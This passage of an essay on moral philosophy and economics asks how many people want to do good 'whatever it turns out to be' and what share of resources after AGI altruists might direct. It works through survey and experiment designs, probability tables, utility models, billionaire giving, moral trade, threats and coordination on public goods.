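Someone who wants to do whatever is best has a reason to listen to people who have thought harder about ethics than she has, just as someone who wants to be healthy has a reason to listen to doctors. So willingness to defer on moral questions might seem a good sign of the de dicto motive.

But people can refuse moral advice for other reasons. People can check whether a doctor's patients get better, but nobody can check a moral expert's record in the same way, and experts in ethics disagree about a great deal. A person may also think that she must understand why something is right before she acts on it. Ruth moved her money because she found an argument convincing. She might have refused if her friend had only told her that most philosophers preferred the other charity.

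People can also take moral advice without having the motive, perhaps to save time or to have someone else to blame. The same is true of advice from AI. A man who asks a chatbot whether to tell his brother about their father's debts may want help being a good brother, and he would be annoyed if it questioned whether brothers deserve special treatment. If researchers found that most people followed AI advice on such problems, that would show that they trust the AI, but not that they would let it change their aims.

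### A question that would measure it

To measure the de dicto motive directly, a survey would have to ask people what they would do if they learned that their aims were mistaken. It could start by asking each respondent which cause or group she would most like to support with a large fortune, and then ask:

- Before spending the money, would you spend a year finding out whether something else is morally more important?
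- If you became convinced that something else was more important, even something that seems strange to you now, how much of the money would you move to it?
- If a wiser and better-informed version of you had reached that conclusion, but you didn't yet understand why, how much would you move?

The answers could differ a lot. Dreier's suggestible person might say no to the first question but move everything in the second. Ruth might move everything in the second and nothing in the third. Sun and Goodwin asked about character traits. Goodwin and Darley asked about the status of moral claims, as did Pölzler and Wright. None of them asked anything close to these questions.

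A simple agreement scale would not work well, because few people would deny wanting to do what is right, just as few of Caviola and colleagues' participants denied wanting their donations to do the greatest good. It is harder to agree just to be polite when a question asks about amounts of money, but the money would still be imaginary.

An experiment could give each participant $100 of real money to donate to charity and ask her to name her favourite cause. The experimenters would then offer one group the help of a panel that would choose the best charity within that cause. They would offer the other group a panel that could also send the money to a different cause if it judged that cause better. If 50% of the first group and 15% of the second accepted, the 35-percentage-point difference would suggest that many people trust the panel to serve their aims but not to replace them. The 15% could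 overstate the number of people who want to do what is good, whatever it turns out to be, since some participants might not care much where the money went. It could also understate the number, since some who would gladly change their aims might want to hear the panel's reasons first.

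## From a share of people to a share of resources after AGI

If 3% of people are impartial, scope-sensitive altruists, 3% of the world's resources after AGI won't necessarily go to whatever does the most good. Altruists might lose interest once they were rich, or might never become rich. But a much smaller share could be enough if they could strike good bargains with everyone else.

### Five premises

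An argument from the number of altruists today to a good use of resources after AGI needs five premises:

1. A share *p* of people have the disposition now.
2. The disposition survives great wealth and power.
3. Resource-holders, the people who decide how to use the world's wealth after AGI, resemble the population.
4. Those with the disposition would try to find out what is morally best and would act on the answer.
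5. Their share of resources would be large enough to matter.

The first four give a formula for the altruists' share of resources:

*p* × *s* × *k* × *m*

Here *s* is the fraction of altruists who stay altruistic when they become rich. The factor *k* compares altruists' share of resources with their share of the population, so it is 1 if resource-holders are a fair sample and 2 if altruists control twice as much as their numbers would suggest. The last factor, *m*, is the fraction of the remaining altruists who would look for what is best and then do it. Suppose that half of altruists stay altruistic, resource-holders are a fair sample, and one altruist in ten would follow a moral argument wherever it led:

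3% × 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.15%

Nobody seems to have measured *s*, *k* or *m*, so the values in this example are made up. The 3% comes from the survey of American online workers, with a threshold of 6 on both scales. A threshold of 5 gives 14%, and the guess about students who would take major action gives 0.4%. None of these figures measures whether people want to do good de dicto, so *m* could be far below 1.

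Moorhouse and MacAskill would count 0.15% as a meaningful minority, since it is 1,500 times their floor of one in a million. That floor is about 8,000 people today, according to a footnote in their Forethought essay. The floor is a rough figure that they don't derive from a model, and it depends on favourable conditions for trade.

The formula leaves out people who are not committed altruists today but would spend most of a vast fortune altruistically. They could far outnumber the people it counts.

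### Ten people picked at random

The number of resource-holders matters as well as the number of altruists. If *n* people hold all the resources and each is an independent random pick from the population, the chance that at least one of them has the disposition is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table includes a share of 0.03%, which is roughly the proportion of adults in rich countries who would be giving under a 10% pledge in a typical year if they all knew about the pledge.

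| Share with the disposition | 1 resource-holder | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 14% | 78% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.4% | 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

With ten resource-holders, the answer is "probably" if we use a mild threshold on a questionnaire, but "almost certainly not" if we use a guess about real commitment.

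If resource-holders have equal shares, the altruists' expected share is *p* however many holders there are, but the risk is greater when there are fewer. If *p* is 3% and there are a million holders, altruists would almost certainly hold very close to 3% of everything. With ten holders, the outcome would depend on a few people's values, with a 74% chance that altruists would hold nothing and a 23% chance that exactly one altruist would hold a tenth. Wide ownership therefore makes it likely that altruists have something to bargain with, but also that they are a small minority whom others can outvote.

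Ten real resource-holders might be colleagues, relatives or members of one government, and people who gain power together often think alike, so their values would not be independent. If all ten had the same values, the chance of finding an altruist among them would be 3%, compared with 26% if they were picked independently.

### Who the resource-holders might be

Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, tends to concentrate power, because human labour would soon become worthless and whoever could spend the most on computing would have access to the most intelligence. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, write that the share of income going to owners of capital may rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain, and they compare proposals for sharing the gains.

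Some writers expect today's investors to end up owning most of the universe. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* disputes a scenario in which the distribution of wealth before AGI turns into permanent property rights over space. It argues that nobody should accept this as a default, and suggests that people would probably become much more open to redistribution once they could no longer get rich by working. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a future in which a little redistribution and private charity let the poor live in luxury, while a few immortal trillionaires control nearly everything else. *On owning galaxies* rejects the idea that shares in an AI company will buy a galaxy, because property rights may not survive the transition to AGI. If they don't, the resource-holders could be whoever controlled the armies or the AI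 systems, and we could learn little about them from surveys of today's rich.

Each route to power selects for different traits. Equal ownership by everyone would keep *k* close to 1. Competition between investors might favour people who save, and a coup would favour people willing to seize power. Surveys suggest that people with higher incomes are slightly less universalist and altruistic than others, but probably few of the respondents were close to holding great power.

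Even modest selection for or against altruism could greatly change the chance that a small group of resource-holders includes an altruist. Suppose that 3% of people pass some threshold for altruism and that scores follow a bell curve. If resource-holders averaged half a standard deviation more altruistic than the public, 8.4% of them would pass, and a group of ten would have a 58% chance of including at least one altruist. If they averaged half a standard deviation less, 0.9% would pass and the chance would be 8%.

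*Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) argues that selection should favour altruists in the long run, because competition favours patience and most selfish wants concern the near future. Patient investors end up with more money, and people who care about politics a century from now will use their influence to shape it instead of trying to win today. Christiano adds that competition needn't favour selfishness, because people with all sorts of goals have reason to survive and gather resources.

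But patience may increase altruists' share of wealth too slowly. Suppose that altruists begin with 1% of all wealth and reinvest all of a 5% annual return, while everyone else spends half of theirs. After 20 years the altruists would have 1.6%, and it would take them about 190 years to own half. Even with a 50% annual return, it would take about 25 years. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people may make the major decisions before patient people have had time to accumulate most of the wealth. They add that a patient person can also be selfish, or devoted to a misguided ideology.

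Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, uses an equation from evolutionary game theory to examine what ideologues could do to Christiano's argument:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is how fast its values spread, and f̄ is the average rate across the population. A group's share grows whenever its values spread faster than average. In one example, altruists who care about the long-term future start at 1% of the population with a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The fanatics overtake the altruists when each group has about 11% of the population. The altruists' share peaks at just over 20% and then shrinks, while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

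The result follows from the chosen rates, and Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to stay ahead forever. But the example shows that altruists can do better than most people and still lose to a rival that starts out much smaller. Either group might also gain influence out of proportion to its size, altruists by reasoning well and cooperating, and fanatics by seizing power ruthlessly and silencing dissent. Crawford claims only that we shouldn't be confident that the fanatics would lose.

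### Why a weak preference might be enough

A person on an ordinary salary may give strangers nothing and still give away most of a fortune, as the calculation with altruism weights showed. In a more general version of that model, she gets utility from her own consumption (*c*) and from spending on altruistic aims (*g*):

U = *a* ln(*c*) + *b g*

She has total wealth W = *c* + *g*, and the numbers *a* and *b* show how much she cares about each. Another dollar of consumption adds *a*/*c* to her utility, which falls as she consumes more. Another dollar of altruistic spending always adds *b*. She should therefore spend on herself until *a*/*c* = *b*, which happens when

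*c* = *a*/*b*

and give away everything above that. If her wealth is below *a*/*b*, she should give nothing. The table shows the share of their wealth that two people would give away. The second cares a thousand times less about altruistic aims, relative to her own consumption.

| Wealth | *a*/*b* = $1 million | *a*/*b* = $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0% | 0% |
| $10 million | 90% | 0% |
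| $1 billion | 99.9% | 0% |
| $1 trillion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

These two women's donations were indistinguishable when each had $1 million, and the women would behave almost identically with $1 trillion. If the model is right, a count of strongly committed altruists greatly understates how much people would give after AGI. The number of people who care at all (*b* > 0) and what they count as an altruistic aim would matter more than that count.

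A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* similarly expects that there will be far more resources in space than we could use for the welfare of everyone now alive. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that most resources would probably go to the desires that level off most slowly, but doubt that those desires would be altruistic.

Someone might think that 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good for her as 1,000, or want as many happy copies of herself as possible. Others might want ever more shrines to themselves, or larger works of art than a rival has. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, gives the example of collecting galaxies "like stamps". Adding a want of this kind (*y*) to the model gives

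U = *a* ln(*c*) + *d y* + *b g*

If *d* is even slightly larger than *b*, she spends nothing on altruistic aims, however rich she is. The argument from abundance therefore depends on altruism being the strongest of a person's unlimited wants. Researchers have not surveyed people about what they would want once they had everything they could use.

Ideology raises a similar problem. If a man spent a galaxy's worth of resources spreading his religion and never asked whether anything else was better, his spending would count as *g* in the model, but he would not satisfy the fourth premise.

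There is also a historical objection to the model. In the discussion of *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, a participant observes that people today are much richer than their ancestors but do not clearly give a larger fraction of their income to charity. The comparison is difficult because governments now do much of what charities once did, but the model gives no obvious reason why generosity would not have increased already.

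### What billionaires give

Billionaires are the closest thing to a test of the model, since most of them have far more money than they could spend on ordinary comforts. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At an assumed real return of 5%, they could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer. They give away about $50 billion a year, which is roughly 6% of that return and 0.3% of their wealth.

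The $50 billion is itself an estimate. According to Forethought's notes, people with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth. If billionaires give in proportion to their wealth, their share of the giving is $40–50 billion.

Six percent is not much more than the 3.7% of income that members of the public reported giving in Law and colleagues' study, although billionaires are thousands of times richer. If billionaires chose causes the way American donors in general do, about one donated dollar in twenty, or 0.3% of their return, would go to organisations that work on international affairs.

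But billionaires also consume only a small part of their return. Forethought suggests that giving may make up 20–50% of what they spend, because they reinvest most of their income. If so, they spend $100–250 billion a year on themselves and others, and reinvest the remaining $550–700 billion. Some may plan to give that money away later, while others may want to keep control of a company or leave everything to their children. We can't infer from their present giving how much of the reinvested money will eventually go to altruistic aims.

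A different model fits the 6% better. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), one of the possibilities is that people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on altruistic aims, whatever the price. For example, someone with the utility function

U = (1 − *f*) ln(*c*) + *f* ln(*g*)

always gives away the fraction *f* of her wealth. If *f* is 6%, she gives $6,000 out of $100,000 and $60 billion out of $1 trillion. Wealth has no effect on the share. The essay adds that people rarely give more when they learn how much good the best charities do, which also suggests a fixed budget.

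A fixed 6% of resources would still be an enormous amount of money after AGI. But it would be a small part of the total, and if the value of the future depends on what people do with most of its resources, most of that value would go unrealised unless altruists could trade for more.

### Trading with the majority

Moral trade is an exchange that at least one side makes to improve the world. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about littering. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. They also imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin that shows Julius Caesar. He could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because hardly anyone else wants them as much.

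Distant galaxies might be like those coins. Suppose that 1,000 people each own a thousandth of the Milky Way and 1,000 distant galaxies. One of them is an altruist who thinks a galaxy can support equally good lives wherever it is. The other 999 want to live near home and have little use for the rest. The altruist offers them her part of the Milky Way, in exchange for 500 distant galaxies from each. Every buyer's holding at home grows by 0.1%, and the altruist ends up with

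1,000 + (999 × 500) = 500,500

galaxies, or about half of all the distant ones. She started with a thousandth.

The example favors the altruist, because the others might hold out for a better price. It also assumes that only she wants distant galaxies. If 99 of the others wanted them for copies of themselves, they would bid against her. How much she could buy depends on the share of altruists among people with unlimited wants, rather than their share of the whole population.

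Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly unlimited wants as in the whole population. They reason that few people today want things on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruistic. If they are right, altruists who make up 0.4% of the population would make up about 4% of people with such wants. The multiplier can't apply to common traits, since it would turn 14% into 140%, and it could shrink if great wealth or advice from AI gave more people unlimited wants.

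People with unlimited wants have less to gain from trading with each other. If a hedonist and a lover of freedom each own a galaxy, they could both try to create people who are blissful and free. But Forethought's essay on public goods explains that even a perfect compromise would only double what each gets, because there are two galaxies. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by the standards of a hundred different moral views.

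Similar views can also be harder to combine than different ones. Two people who worship different gods both want temples, and no building can be wholly devoted to both gods. Either might reach an agreement with an environmentalist more easily.

#### When trade fails

Trade requires people to keep their promises. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make contracts much easier to write and enforce. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* is less optimistic about deals between galaxies that have no shared authority. If one side cheats, the other may keep honoring the deal for two million years before it finds out, and the cheat's other partners may take even longer to find out.

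Laws could also prevent trades that would do a lot of good. A majority might ban something it doesn't value, even if a minority thinks it is the best use of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to rich countries' bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people don't value highly but some value very much. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody among them who holds the correct moral view and would trade to promote it.

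Threats are probably the most serious problem. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he has fewer resources left for doing good. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. People with good values may be especially vulnerable, because they care about so many potential victims and are less willing to make threats themselves.

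The damage depends on how much bad outcomes weigh against good ones. Forethought considers a case in which 1% of all resources go towards carrying out threats. If good and bad count equally, and the other 99% of resources do as much good as possible, the total is

0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

and the future loses only 2% of its potential value. If a resource can do a hundred times as much harm as good, the total is

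0.99 − (100 × 0.01) = −0.01

and the future is worse than nothing. In that case, an altruistic minority that was large enough to trade successfully would still not be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that a legal system could reliably stop such threats, partly because it is hard to say exactly what separates a threat from a hard bargain.

### When everyone cares a little

Through trade, people could also act on altruism that is too weak to affect what any of them does alone. In economics, a public good is something that benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries.

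Forethought illustrates this with ten billion people who share $100 trillion. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is what she spends on basic needs, y is what she spends on private wants without limit, such as copies of herself, and g is what everyone together spends on a shared good, such as new civilisations full of happy people. She values a dollar of private wants five billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good.

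Acting alone, she would buy basics until another dollar on them was worth no more than a dollar on private wants, which happens at $400. She would spend the rest on private wants. But if all ten billion people agreed to act together, each dollar she gave up would add $10 billion to the shared good, which is worth

10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05

to her. That is twice as much as a dollar of private wants, so she would put all her money beyond $100 of basics into the shared good.

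| Who holds the $100 trillion | Basics | Private wants | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | nearly everything | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

None of these people would count as an altruist on any scale, yet together they would spend 99% of their wealth on something they all think is good. This is a reason to spread power widely. It also suggests that what most people care about weakly could matter more than the number of people who care strongly.

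With other preferences, concentrated power can lead to more altruistic spending. Suppose everyone wants one unit of resources for herself and, beyond that, cares only a little about the good of others. A single ruler would keep one unit and give away the rest, whereas ten billion people who couldn't coordinate would keep ten billion units. Coordination might not change this if they cared little enough about the shared good. If people instead give a fixed fraction of their wealth, neither coordination nor the distribution of power affects the share they give.

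Coordinating to fund a public good is difficult because everyone would like the others to contribute. People could sign a contract that takes effect only if everybody signs, but then a single refusal would block it. If it took effect when 90% signed, each person could hope to be among the 10% who contributed nothing. Someone might also use advanced technology to alter her own preferences so that she no longer wanted the good and nobody would ask her to contribute. Forethought thinks taxes are the best available solution, but they would work only if some form of government survived.

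The essay also describes how even a single ruler might fund shared goods. If she believes that the universe contains many people who reason as she does, she might take her own choice of the shared good as evidence that they have chosen it too. This only works if she also accepts an unusual theory of rational choice.

People might also agree on the wrong things, such as setting aside most of space as a nature reserve or spending vast sums on punishing wrongdoers. Smaller groups could also split off. A nationalist who values a benefit to her country 100 times as much as a benefit to everyone would rather coordinate with one billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. This possibility is hard to dismiss, because Cappelen and colleagues found that people in most countries favour compatriots over foreigners even when the money is hypothetical.

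### Other people's numbers

Few published estimates exist of how much of the future's resources altruists will direct, and none is based on a count of people. In an online debate about whether humans would stay mostly selfish after AGI, one participant guessed that people would spend perhaps 10–20% of resources well. He thought billionaires' behaviour suggested about 10%, but was somewhat more optimistic for other reasons.

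Christiano expects a mixture of humanity's long-term values to be about ten times worse than his own, by his own standards, and probably not a thousand times worse. He also thinks that deliberate altruism would create most of the future's value even if altruists controlled only 1% of resources, because selfish people have little motive to create large populations or to make sure that future minds are happy. If he is right, a small share of altruists could matter a great deal even without trade, although most of the possible value would still be lost.

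In his summary for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is about 5–10% of the best achievable. He sets aside the risk of futures with vast suffering, which could make the estimate much lower. The estimate is about value, not who controls resources, and it allows for altruists using a large share of resources badly or trading well with a very small one.

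Another participant in the online debate objected that selfish spending can do harm as well as fail to do good. People today put far more money into factory farming than into reducing the suffering it causes. The first participant replied that better technology should remove most side effects of this kind, since the cheapest way to make meat would eventually involve no animals. If he is wrong, even the optimistic guess could leave little net value. Suppose that altruists spend 10% of resources well, and that each unit of the other 90% does a tenth as much harm as a well-spent unit does good. The total would be

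0.10 − (0.90 × 0.10) = 0.01

which is a tenth of what the altruists' spending would have achieved if everyone else's had been harmless.
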